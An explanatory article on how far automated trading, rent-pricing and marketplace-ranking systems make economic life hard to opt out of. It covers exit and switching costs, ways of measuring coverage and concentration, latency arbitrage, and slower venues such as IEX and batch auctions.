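# How far automated trading, pricing and ranking systems make economic life hard to opt out of

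## What does it mean to opt out of an automated market?

Automated economic systems are computer programs that carry out or guide decisions that brokers, shopkeepers and clerks once made, such as when to buy a share, what rent to ask and which kettles a shopper sees first. Most people who deal with these programs never chose to. A saver encounters them through a pension, a tenant through a rent quote, and a small seller through the search rankings that affect whether customers find her.

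Opting out of an automated trading, pricing or ranking system means declining to deal with it while still taking part in the activity it serves. Someone who sells all her shares and keeps the money in a drawer has escaped trading algorithms, but only by giving up shares altogether. The useful test is whether she can keep investing without the algorithms, and what she loses if she does.

### Three kinds of system

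If a pension fund wants to buy half a million shares in one company and sends the whole order to the exchange at once, it uses up the cheapest offers and drives up the price it pays. To avoid this, the fund or its broker uses an algorithm that splits the order into many small ones and sends them to the market over time. In a research review, staff at the SEC (2014), the US stock market regulator, distinguish these algorithms from high-frequency trading, which depends on reacting faster than others, often within millionths of a second.

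Funds use such algorithms routinely. Jim Liptak, director of equities at Colorado's public employee pension fund, told Markets Media that the fund traded most of its domestic orders this way. In a survey by the trade magazine The TRADE (2025), long-only funds, which buy shares to hold and do not bet on falls, gave ease of use, consistent results, less effect on the price and more productive traders as their leading reasons for using algorithms. Funds can use these algorithms without letting software pick the shares. Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) quotes Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's $2.1 trillion fund, as ruling out automated investment decisions for now, though the fund cuts its costs by using AI to judge when to trade.

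Pricing software is the second kind. If a building's manager uses RealPage, a Texas company, the rent quoted to a tenant began as one of the recommendations that its software issues every day. Landlords do not have to follow them, Newsday notes. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on competing landlords' non-public data, and that some of its features limited price cuts and aligned rents between competitors. RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported. A federal judge approved the deal the following May (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

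The third kind is the ranking system, which sets the order in which offers appear, or whether they appear at all. A shopper who searches Amazon for "kettle" gets a list too long to read to the end. How far down she looks depends on her search cost, the time and effort of looking further. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), an analysis of more than two million Amazon products, found that search costs were high in many categories and varied a good deal. A place near the top is worth more to a seller when shoppers' search costs are higher.

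The three cases differ in delegated authority, the degree to which software's output takes effect without a human decision. The fund chooses what to buy and leaves the timing to the program. The landlord can overrule the rent the software suggests, whether or not he often does. The ranking of the kettles takes effect as soon as the page loads. The cases also differ in who chose the software. The fund picked its algorithm and can drop it, but the tenant didn't pick the landlord's software and may not know it exists. For her, opting out means finding another landlord.

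### How opting out can fail

Sometimes people have no alternative to an automated market. A tenant who must live near her job may find that the same program sets the rent for every vacant flat she can afford. A complete lack of alternatives is probably rare, because most markets have what economists call an outside option, a way to get the good or service without using the platforms. *Competition and Collusion in Two-Sided Markets with an Outside Option* (2025) gives the example of dating apps, since many people still prefer to meet partners through friends or at school. Ride-hailing competes with buses, scooters and e-bikes.

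More often an alternative exists, but leaving has drawbacks. The seller can build her own website, but fewer people will visit it. The fund can have a human broker work its order by telephone, but it must pay whatever that slower service costs.

People who opt out can also remain indirectly exposed to an automated system because others still use it. A tenant may find a small landlord who has never heard of RealPage but who bases his rent on the asking rents at large buildings nearby. A fund that trades by hand still buys at prices that other people's algorithms helped to form. This exposure can both help and harm the fund. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of unusual stress worse.

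These failures need different remedies. Where there is no alternative, somebody has to build one. Where leaving is difficult, a rule that lets people take their data with them may be enough. Indirect exposure is harder to fix because people who leave can't end it on their own. Others have to change what they do, by agreement or by law.

### Why leaving costs something

One obstacle to opting out is the switching cost, the one-off expense of moving from one system or supplier to another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to any investment that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with the next. Klemperer's examples include closing one bank account and opening another, learning a new software package, and giving up a half-filled frequent-flyer card. In digital services the investment is often data. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*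 (2026) cites Engels's 2016 argument that people who cannot take their data with them lose bargaining power when prices or services change. It also cites Chen and Hitt's 2002 study of online stockbrokers, which found that switching costs varied substantially between brokers. This suggests that firms partly create these costs themselves.

Firms know that customers get stuck, so they compete for them beforehand with low introductory prices. In the simplest economic models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge, and the customer loses nothing overall. Klemperer doubts that the discount usually makes up for the overcharge, and most theoretical models support his view. He also acknowledges that there was little convincing empirical evidence either way, apart from a few laboratory results that suggested higher profits.

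Other people's choices also make it harder to opt out. A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example. In a marketplace, more sellers attract more buyers, and more buyers attract more sellers. Such markets can tip, meaning that a network can win simply because people expect it to. Klemperer points out that users may then settle on a service that is not the best for them because each expects the others to stay.

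A seller can save up to pay a switching cost, but she cannot pay off a network effect, because it depends on the habits of thousands of buyers she has never met. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) write in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs give a vendor power over the customer who has already bought, while network effects give it power over others.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing platforms at once, makes it easier to leave any one of them. Many passengers keep Uber and Lyft on the same phone and take whichever car is cheaper or nearer. A seller who already has shops on two marketplaces can move her stock to the second if the first raises its fees. But she has not opted out of ranking, because the second marketplace ranks her too.

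### Putting a number on it

Exit cost is what a person or firm loses by leaving a system, compared with staying in it:

exit cost = value inside − value outside + switching cost

Suppose a seller earns 100 a year on a platform. She would earn 60 a year off it, and moving would cost her 10. Her exit cost is 100 − 60 + 10 = 50 in the first year and 40 in each year after that. Over five years it comes to 210. Only 10 of that is the cost of moving, so a law that made moving free would do little to change her decision.

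The formula leaves out what she earned before the platform existed, which was 90 a year. Compared with then, she is 10 a year better off if she stays and 30 a year worse off if she leaves, even after she has paid for the move, because the customers who used to find her elsewhere now look on the platform. Her annual exit cost of 40 therefore combines the 10 that the platform added to her income and the 30 that it took from what she could earn elsewhere.

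So dependence and harm are different things. This seller depends heavily on the platform but has gained from it. If she had earned 110 before the platform existed, it would have cost her 10 a year, and leaving would still cost her 50 in the first year. She would stay, and rightly, but she would wish the platform had never been built. An observer can't distinguish these two cases from high exit costs alone.

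In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all the participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. On average, users would pay $28 to have this done for TikTok and $10 for Instagram, and 64% of TikTok's active users were worse off because it exists. The most common reason people gave for staying was the fear of missing out.

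The first figure corresponds to the seller's 40, the gap between being on the platform and being off it while others stay. The second corresponds to her 10, the gap between a world with the platform and a world without it. For the students, the second figure was negative, which the researchers call a product market trap. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report the same reversal in the published article.

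Two things limit how far the result generalizes. The students thought a mass switch-off of Instagram was only about 45% likely, although those who thought it more likely gave even more negative valuations. Their loss was also social, whereas a seller would lose income. Unlike Instagram, map apps kept a large positive value on both questions in the same experiment, so people can depend on a service and still be glad to have it.

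For most automated markets, nobody has run such an experiment. The value of being outside the market is hard to estimate because the person is still in it, and because that value depends on how many others leave at the same time.

### Leaving and complaining

Dissatisfied customers can take their business elsewhere, or they can stay and press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty holds people back from exit and so gives voice a chance to work. Exit and voice can also undermine each other. Hirschman had been puzzled that Nigeria's state railway kept running badly despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain were the first to switch to lorries, and the state covered the lost revenue, so the managers felt little pressure from either exit or voice.

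When leaving is hard, people rely more on voice, meaning complaint and protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines a campaign by users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, against the withdrawal of a model they were attached to. Many relied on ChatGPT for work or study, and some felt that their companion could not exist anywhere else. Unable to leave, they protested. Studying a protest cannot show how many people simply left, but the pattern fits earlier research on platforms, in which protest becomes more likely when leaving is hard and there are few channels for complaint. American tenants used a more formal kind of voice by suing. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, a court approved a $359.9 million settlement in October 2026 with 41 landlords and managers, who denied wrongdoing.

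### What automation may add

Much of the difficulty of opting out comes from ordinary market power, not software. Gillette, for example, repeatedly redesigned its razors so that rivals' blades would not fit. Automation may make such power harder to escape in four ways.

Automation is fast and works at a scale no clerk could match. Pricing software can check rivals' rents every morning for every flat, which a manager working by telephone cannot do. A single change to a ranking rule can move a very large number of sellers up or down the page on the same day.

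An automated market is opaque, so a kettle seller whose orders drop may not know whether the ranking changed, a rival cut its price or demand fell. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* describes 2015 research in which people used the results they could see to guess how Facebook's News Feed worked. Opacity damages both exit and voice, because people who cannot tell that a service has got worse have no reason to leave or complain.

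Finally, automation may add uniformity, applying the same rule to everyone at once. A tenant who thinks a rent is too high normally tries the next building. If that building runs the same program on the same data, its quote is barely independent of the first.

How much uniformity matters in practice is less clear than it may seem. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports on a laboratory market in which people could set prices themselves, take an algorithm's recommendation or let the algorithm decide. When both sellers let it decide, the price stayed at the monopoly level. But people did so only some of the time, and less often as the rounds went on. When only one seller used the algorithm, prices were lower. Once players had gained experience, prices were higher overall in the version without an algorithm than in the versions with one. In that market the algorithm could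 hold the monopoly price only when both sellers let it decide, so much depends on coverage, the share of a market's trades, sales or homes that pass through automated systems.

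## How much of a market do automated systems control, and how is that measured?

People who say that software controls a market may mean any of four things: coverage, delegated authority, the difficulty of opting out, or concentration, which is the extent to which a few firms own the systems. A market can score high on one and low on another. Spell-checkers cover most of what office workers write, and a few companies make most of them, but a writer can easily ignore one or switch it off.

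### Coverage depends on the definition

Most published figures are coverage figures, and the best come from stock markets, where exchanges record every order. Even there, the total depends on how "automated" is defined. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, trading is algorithmic when a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. This definition covers both a pension fund that chooses its own shares and leaves only the timing to a program, and a firm that competes to trade microseconds faster than its rivals. High-frequency trading is a narrower category but is less clearly defined. In the United States it had no precise legal or regulatory definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014).

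Economists at ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, showed how much the choice of method matters by measuring the same trades in two ways. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) collected data on 100 shares from nine countries for May 2013. The data included about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, most of them sent to place, change or cancel orders.

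For one estimate, researchers sorted 394 trading groups by their main business, using company websites, newspaper articles and industry events, and in some cases checking with supervisors. They classed 20 groups as high-frequency traders and counted everything those 20 traded, which came to 24% of the value traded.

The other estimate was based on how fast a firm acted, not on what it called itself. It included all of a firm's trading in a particular share if the quickest 10% of the firm's changes to and cancellations of its orders in that share came within 100 milliseconds of placing them. The result was 43%.

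Investment banks account for most of the gap between the two measures. They contributed 22 of the 43 points under the speed test, but the list left them out. The 20 listed firms contributed 19 points under the speed test, compared with 24 under the list, because they traded more slowly in some shares. The extreme case is Spain, where no listed firm was a direct member of the exchange, so high-frequency trading was 0% by the list and 32% by the speed test.

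Bouveret and colleagues treat the two results as a lower and an upper bound. The list misses the fast desks inside banks. The speed test probably overcounts, because if a bank has one fast desk trading a share, the test also counts the bank's slow client orders in that share. Results from auctions, in which an exchange collects orders and fills them all at one price, also suggest overcounting. The listed firms accounted for only 3% of the value traded in auctions, but the speed test attributed 32% to high-frequency traders. The speed test's estimate also depends on its cut-off, falling to 37% at 50 milliseconds and rising to 60% at 500. Counting orders instead of money gives higher figures, 58% for the list and 76% for the speed test, because fast traders cancel so many of their orders.

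WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reported that when the study appeared, Christian Voigt of the trading-software firm Fidessa asked whether its assumptions were driving the results. To a large extent, they clearly were. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure given without its definition, but a weaker objection to a range with both ends explained.

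India's National Stock Exchange publishes more recent figures every month. Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Pulse*, put algorithmic trading at 57% of turnover in ordinary shares from April to June 2026, up from 39% in the financial year 2014–15. In equity derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on share prices, the share was 66%, down from 70% in 2024–25.

The exchange also publishes the share of turnover from co-location, in which traders rent space for their computers next to the exchange's own. It was 43.0% for shares and 58.8% for equity derivatives in the same three months. India's 43.0% can't be compared with ESMA's 43% for Europe, because the two figures measure different things. Bouveret and colleagues warned against using co-location to identify high-frequency trading, because brokers who trade only for clients may rent the space too. In their European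 sample, co-located members accounted for about 75% of the value traded.

American figures often describe investors' own orders, not the whole market. According to *U.S. equity market trends 2025*, by the market research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich, institutional investors send nearly 40% of their share trading through algorithms. The firm interviewed 253 traders at such investors in North America between January and June 2025. The rest of the trading may also involve algorithms, since a broker who takes an order by telephone may hand it to one. In program trades, an investor trades a whole basket of shares together. Crisil Coalition Greenwich found that American managers executed 46% of these trades electronically in 2024, up from 35% in 2022.

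None of these figures measures how likely an ordinary investor is to trade with a fast trader. If fast traders do 24% of all buying and selling, they could be on the other side of anywhere from none to nearly a third of everyone else's trades, depending on how much they trade with one another. The share is zero if they trade only with one another, and 24/76 if they never do.

### The 60–75% figure

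People often repeat that computers do 60–75% of American share trading. One version, in the WatersTechnology trade-press article *Predatory Algorithms On the Prowl*, cites data from early 2010. There the range is for the New York Stock Exchange's daily volume, not for the whole country, and the estimate is not attributed to anyone.

The range most likely comes from a few 2009 press estimates, which the SEC's *Large Trader Reporting System* (2010) collects in a footnote. Reuters had put high-frequency trading at 60% of American share volume, the *Wall Street Journal* at more than half, and an article in *Advanced Trading* at 73%. No primary count of trades has turned up behind the range.

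These estimates also covered only high-frequency trading. They don't measure automated trading in general, whose share would have been higher still if the estimates were right. They are more than sixteen years old, and the share was changing quickly even then: another estimate, cited in the SEC's footnote, put it below 25% five years earlier.

### Who owns the systems

Coverage doesn't distinguish a market that depends on one program from a market with dozens of rival programs. For that, economists commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

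HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares written as fractions, the index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for a market of ten equal firms. Competition authorities usually write the shares as percentages, which makes the maximum 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40% adds sixteen times as much as a firm with 10%. Bouveret and colleagues used the index to measure how widely trading in each stock was spread across exchanges, not who owned the algorithms.

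In a hypothetical city, one vendor's program sets the rent for 40% of the homes, and small landlords set the rest by hand. Some years later, four vendors' programs each set the rent for 20% of the homes, or 80% in total.

| | One vendor | Four vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 80% |
| Largest vendor's share of homes | 40% | 20% |
| HHI across all homes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| HHI across software-priced homes only | 1 | 0.25 |
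| Homes with rents set by hand | 60% | 20% |

Coverage has doubled from 40% to 80% of homes, while the largest vendor's share has halved from 40% to 20%. The concentration index for the whole city is still 0.16, because one vendor with 40% of homes (0.4²) adds as much to it as four vendors with 20% each (4 × 0.2²). The small landlords are too small to affect it. If the analyst leaves out the hand-priced homes, the index falls by three-quarters, from 1 to 0.25, and the market looks far more competitive.

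A tenant who wants to avoid one particular vendor can now do so in 80% of homes, up from 60%. But a tenant who doesn't want software to set her rent at all can choose from only 20% of homes, down from 60%, even though concentration has fallen.

The four vendors may also be less separate than they look. If they buy the same data or build on the same underlying model, their quotes will tend to move together, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In the worst case, one system covers 80% of the city's homes under four brand names, and the index across all homes is 0.8², or 0.64. Company records would not show this, so somebody would have to compare the programs' outputs.

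In May 2026, 2.6% of active investors accounted for 92.3% of share turnover on the Indian exchange, according to TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026), a summary on an investors' forum. This figure measures concentration among traders, but it doesn't show whether these investors each wrote their own software or all rent it from the same supplier.

### How much the software decides

Suppose a pricing program calculates a rent of $1,400 for an empty flat. If the manager has to enter the rent himself, the figure is a recommendation. If $1,400 goes on the website at noon unless he changes it, the figure is a default. If it goes straight to the website without giving him a chance to change it, it is an automatic action. Coverage is the same in all three cases because the same software priced the same flat. But the manager's role in setting the rent can affect what people pay, as the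 sellers' role did in the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* when both sellers let the software decide.

Analysts usually measure delegated authority by the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that a person changes or rejects. If a manager receives 200 suggested rents and changes 10, the rate is 5%. Analysts can then multiply the software's coverage by the share of outputs left unchanged to find how much of the market it controls. A program that covers 80% of homes, but whose suggested rents managers change half the time, sets the final rent for 40% of homes, which is less than a program that covers 50% and has no rents changed.

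A low override rate is hard to interpret, though. The manager may agree with the program, may have stopped checking it, or may disagree but have to justify every change to his employer. Researchers can help separate these cases by having him write down his own rent for each flat before he sees the program's. If his figure would have differed for 60 of the 200 flats and he still changes only 10, the program has changed 50 rents, so it effectively decided a quarter of them. From the 5% override rate alone, a reader could have inferred a much larger or much smaller share. Even the 10 rents he did change may be closer to the program's figure than they would have been without it.

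Vendors can tell from their own logs how often users override their systems, but they have little reason to publish the rate. Many ranking systems have no such rate. On a shopping site, for example, a seller can't overrule her product's position on the page, and a shopper can only scroll past it.

### Legal tests that stand in for control

Regulators need tests they can apply without years of argument, and these tend to measure size. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large firms whose platforms stand between businesses and their customers. The European Commission presumes that a firm is one if it meets all of these conditions:

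- It has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
- It provides the same platform service in at least three member states.
- That service has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

A business that would collapse without the platform counts the same toward the 10,000 as one that would hardly notice its loss. The Commission can depart from the count after a closer look, and has done so in both directions. In 2023 it decided not to designate Gmail and Outlook.com, which met the thresholds, because it accepted Alphabet's and Microsoft's arguments that the services were not gateways of the relevant kind. In 2024 it designated the iPad's operating system, partly because it found that users were locked in, even though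 the system had too few end users to meet the thresholds.

The Act also applies only to a fixed list of services, including marketplaces, search engines and operating systems. Pricing programs and trading algorithms are not on it. Adding them would not help tenants much under the present thresholds, which count a program's users. The landlord is the user, so tenants, who are exposed only indirectly, would not be counted.

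German competition law has a test that comes closer to measuring how hard it is for a firm to leave. Under section 20 of the Act against Restraints of Competition, a firm is dependent on another if it lacks sufficient and reasonable alternatives and the other firm's power clearly outweighs its own. In the *Rossignol* case of 1975, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a sports shop could depend on a single famous ski brand, even though it could stock other makes, because customers expected a good shop to carry that brand. In 2021 the legislature extended the protection from small and medium-sized firms to firms of any size and explicitly included intermediary platforms in the rule.

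Judges who apply this test compare the firm's position with what it could get elsewhere, as the exit-cost formula does. But they decide yes or no, one dispute at a time, so their rulings don't add up to a statistic. The test also protects only businesses, not tenants or savers, who can be as stuck as any ski shop.

The same German act also presumes that a firm with 40% of a market is dominant. In the imaginary city, the single vendor meets that test whether the market is all homes or only the software-priced ones. None of the four later vendors meets it under either definition, but they would fall under a separate presumption for groups of five or fewer firms that together hold two-thirds of a market. They could rebut that presumption by showing that they really compete with one another. This would not show whether a tenant could find a rent set by hand.

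### Which measure fits opting out

Exit cost is the right measure because it is the only one of the four that compares staying with leaving. Coverage can make the less dependent of two sellers look more dependent. Suppose one seller makes $80 of every $100 in sales on a marketplace, but her customers know her brand and $60 of that would follow her to her own website. Another makes only $40 of every $100 there, and none of it would follow him. She would lose $20 in sales by leaving and he would lose $40, although by coverage she looks twice as dependent. The share of Amazon's sales that goes through the Buy Box, the panel with the "Add to Cart" button, and the number of homes that landlords price with software are both coverage figures of this kind.

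The share of a market that automated systems control is one factor in how hard they are to avoid. When hand-priced homes fall from 60% of a city to 20%, a tenant who wants one has to search longer and settle for less. In trading, the Greenwich survey suggests that large investors have other ways to trade, since they still send more than 60% of their business by other routes. It doesn't show what those routes cost, or whether the same investors could move the rest of their business to them at a similar price.

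Hardly anyone collects data on exit costs, and experiments like the one by Bursztyn and colleagues are rare. The Indian exchange can publish its algorithmic share every month because it already holds the records. Measuring a seller's exit cost would require combining the platform's records of what she earned before she left with her own records of what she earned afterwards, and the two don't share them.

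Tax authorities could in principle see both. Even then, the sellers who leave are likely to be those who expected to lose least, so an average from their accounts would understate what leaving would cost those who stayed.

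## Can an investor avoid high-speed trading algorithms?

Ordinary investors lose very little to high-speed traders, and they can avoid some of that loss. Professional dealers who compete with those traders lose more. Share trading is one of the few automated markets where researchers have estimated what people lose by staying in, at least for one kind of algorithm. Their estimates cover how much the fastest traders earn from other people's out-of-date prices. Regulators and exchanges also publish how much trading takes place where speed matters less.

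### How a race works

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell. When a new order matches a standing one, the exchange's computer makes the trade at the standing order's price. If two standing orders have the same price, the older one trades first. The computer processes messages one at a time, in the order they reach it.

Many standing orders belong to market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell the same share all day. A market maker might buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.00, earning the difference, known as the spread.

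Suppose a market maker is offering to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 when the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and the shares are now worth £10.02. The market maker's computer tries to cancel the offer, but at almost the same moment other fast firms send orders to buy at £10.00. If one of those orders arrives before the cancellation, the firm that sent it pays £10,000 for shares worth £10,020. It makes £20, and the market maker loses £20. This is called latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an out-of-date price before the firm quoting it can change it.

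Nobody in this race has inside information, because every fast firm saw the price jump in Chicago. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the exchange's rules create the profit that the firms race for. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, so one firm always comes first, even if they all react at the same instant with the same equipment. If six equally fast firms race and one of them is the market maker that posted the offer, it will cancel in time in only one race in six on average.

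A market maker can't know which of its offers will go out of date, so it charges every customer slightly more, including those who take no part in high-speed races. If it loses £20 in a race once for every 50 ordinary customers who buy 1,000 shares, it needs about 40p extra from each of them to cover the loss.

### Counting races in London

Ordinary market data can't reveal these races because they record only the orders that took effect, not those that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the failed orders. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator where two of the three worked, used its legal powers to obtain them. The records hold about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015, for every share in the FTSE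 350 index of large British listed companies.

The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price and at least one succeeded while another failed. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have reacted to the first. That window averaged about 200 microseconds, or millionths of a second.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, it would have had no more than about four near-coincidences a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average margin was 79 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the messages arrived so close together that the exchange's equipment processed the later one first.

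Races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet races accounted for about 22% of the value traded in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82% of the races and also lost most often, because they took part in nearly all of them. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against standing orders in races but had placed only 42% of those orders. Everyone else had placed the other 58%, so on balance the six were taking from slower firms.

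The study covers one exchange and uses data from 2015. Equipment has become faster since then, so the margins are probably thinner now. It is unknown whether the races now account for a larger or smaller share of trading.

### 42 pence or 53 pence

The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner, but together the races were worth about £132,000 a day on the London exchange. To show what this means for investors, Aquilina and colleagues express this total as a tax on trading, in basis points (hundredths of one per cent).

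The researchers report two rates, which their summary gives as "roughly 0.5" basis points. Race profits equal 0.42 basis points of all trading. The races themselves make up about a fifth of that trading, and the same profits equal 0.53 basis points of the remaining four-fifths, where ordinary investors trade.

On a £10,000 trade, 0.42 basis points is 42p and 0.53 is 53p, which is the better estimate for an investor who isn't racing. That investor paid about £3.17 in total to trade at once instead of waiting for a better price, measured from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Stamp duty of 0.5% on £10,000 of British shares is £50.

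Both rates depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trading in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Cost per £10,000, spread over all trading | 20p | 42p | 74p |
| Cost per £10,000, spread over trading outside races | 22p | 53p | £1.31 |
| Fall in trading costs if races ended | 7% | 17% | 42% |

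The last row assumes that competition would force market makers to pass on everything they saved. If it didn't, investors would gain less.

### A slower exchange

One way to avoid the race is to trade where speed gives less of an advantage. IEX, an American stock exchange that opened in 2016, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explains the mechanism. Price data from other exchanges don't pass through the coil, so IEX's software can often detect that a price is about to change, and cancel or reprice an out-of-date offer while an order to trade against it is still in the cable.

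An investor loses almost nothing by accepting IEX's delay, since a blink lasts several hundred times as long. IEX says it handled 4.3% of all US share trading in the third quarter of 2026, 8.6% of trading on exchanges, and 13.5% of exchange trading in S&P 500 companies during normal hours. Cboe, a rival exchange operator, reported in its monthly briefing *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) that IEX's overall share grew by more than 70% between 2024 and the first half of 2026, though it fell back in June.

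IEX protects investors against one thing that algorithms do, but they still deal with algorithms there, because computers match its orders and most of its customers probably send them by computer.

### Auctions

A batch auction removes the advantage of speed, because all its trades happen at one price. If a share's value jumps from £10.00 to £10.02 while the exchange is still collecting orders, the market maker has time to cancel its offer. Even if it doesn't, the firms that want the shares must outbid one another, and arriving 5 microseconds earlier doesn't help.

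Europe already has many frequent batch auctions, some lasting only a few milliseconds. According to ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), their share of trading doubled between 2022 and 2025, and reached 7.9% in the last quarter of 2025. Some firms that gave ESMA their views said the auctions reduce the race for speed, while others said they were not very transparent and did little to establish prices.

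Investors' wish to avoid fast traders may not fully explain the growth of batch auctions. ESMA suggests that part of the attraction may be that these auctions can fill orders at prices between the standard price steps. An EU cap on dark trading, in which orders stay hidden until they execute, may also have pushed business towards them. Dark trading at prices copied from other venues was suspended in 355 securities in October 2025, and batch-auction volume in those securities then rose.

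Closing auctions are much bigger. At the end of the day an exchange gathers orders for several minutes and sets one closing price, which funds use to value their holdings. In ESMA's 2014 study, specialist high-speed firms did very little of the trading in these auctions. A fund that tracks an index wants the closing price anyway, so it gives up almost nothing by trading in the auction.

Other investors have to wait for the close. If a share typically moves by 1% in a day, an investor who holds back a £10,000 order until then to save 53p may gain or lose about £100. Over many trades the gains and losses should roughly cancel out, but a person who needs to sell one holding this morning may reasonably prefer to pay the 53p.

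### Trading away from the exchange

Investors can also avoid the public order book by trading in a dark pool, a venue that does not display orders before they execute, or directly with a dealer. Off-exchange trading made up 50.6% of U.S. share volume in 2025, the first year it exceeded half, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). Dealers handled 81.3% of off-exchange volume, and alternative trading systems, which include dark pools, handled the rest. According to Cboe's monthly briefings, the off-exchange share was just under half in June 2026 and 50.1% in July.

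In Europe the move away from continuous order books has been slower but is clear in ESMA's figures for trading in European Economic Area shares:

| Where the trading took place | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous order books on traditional exchanges | 35% | 27% |
| Continuous order books on other platforms | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| Closing and intraday auctions | 18% | 19.3% |
| Frequent batch auctions | 3.1% | 6.2% |
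| Dark trading on exchanges and platforms | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Dealers filling clients' orders from their own account | 5.4% | 8.9% |

The rest was mostly negotiated deals and private trades between firms. The share of trading on continuous order books, where races happen, fell from about 54% to about 45%.

ESMA also measured how much of all this trading was "addressable liquidity", meaning trades that another firm or client could have joined. Transfers within one banking group, for example, don't count. The addressable share stayed at 85–90% throughout the four years, so the trading that left the continuous order books remained, on the whole, open to other investors.

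But leaving the exchange doesn't always let an investor avoid fast traders. Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trader, is also one of the largest dealers filling small American investors' orders off the exchange. Dark pools have races too, because many of them copy their prices from an exchange and the copy can be out of date. A 2016 study of British dark pools by Aquilina and others estimated the potential profit from these races at about £4.2 million a year. A later study by Aquilina and colleagues estimated the profit from races in British shares as a whole at about £60 million a year.

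Investors who trade at copied prices depend on others staying in the markets that set those prices. ESMA counts continuous order books and conventional auctions as the places where investors' orders set prices, and their combined share fell from about 72% to 64% between 2022 and 2025. ESMA was not alarmed by the fall but warned that a continued decline could make the reference prices less reliable.

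### Citadel Securities against IEX

Options investors have fewer ways to avoid high-speed trading algorithms. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In the United States, options trade only on exchanges, so an investor can't go to a dealer or a dark pool instead. There are also about 1.5 million listed options, compared with 11,000 stocks. When one stock's price moves, a market maker may have to change hundreds or thousands of option prices, and faster traders can profit from any it hasn't yet changed.

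IEX applied in January 2025 to open an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. The SEC approved it that September. Citadel Securities, which says it handles about 30% of US trading in share options, asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the approval. The court rejected all five of its objections on 29 May 2026.

Two of Citadel's objections were factual. It argued that the SEC had no evidence of latency arbitrage in options and had not shown that IEX's tool would leave ordinary orders unaffected. The judges cited comments from five options market makers who called latency arbitrage common and costly, and noted that Citadel had offered no evidence that it was absent. IEX's data suggested that the tool would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, although the figure for some options could reach 0.2%. Few investors other than latency arbitrageurs can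 time an order to hit those moments.

Citadel also called the tool unfair because it protects market makers when a price is about to move against them but lets the trade go ahead when the move is in their favour. The judges accepted the SEC's reasoning that market makers face a special risk because they must keep quoting all day, and that better quotes would help everyone else. They also rejected the argument that rival exchanges could not compete. IEX's share exchange had used the same delay for years and had only about 3% of the market, according to the SEC's 2025 order.

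The remaining objection concerned a rule that makes IEX itself hard to avoid. When one options exchange displays the best price in the country, other exchanges must generally send orders there rather than fill them at a worse price. Citadel wanted IEX's quotes excluded from this rule because they might disappear before an order arrived, and said the whole market would otherwise have to play a "rigged game". The judges found that the quotes met the rule's definition. Slower market makers therefore get some relief from the race for speed, but other traders have to deal with IEX whenever it displays the best price.

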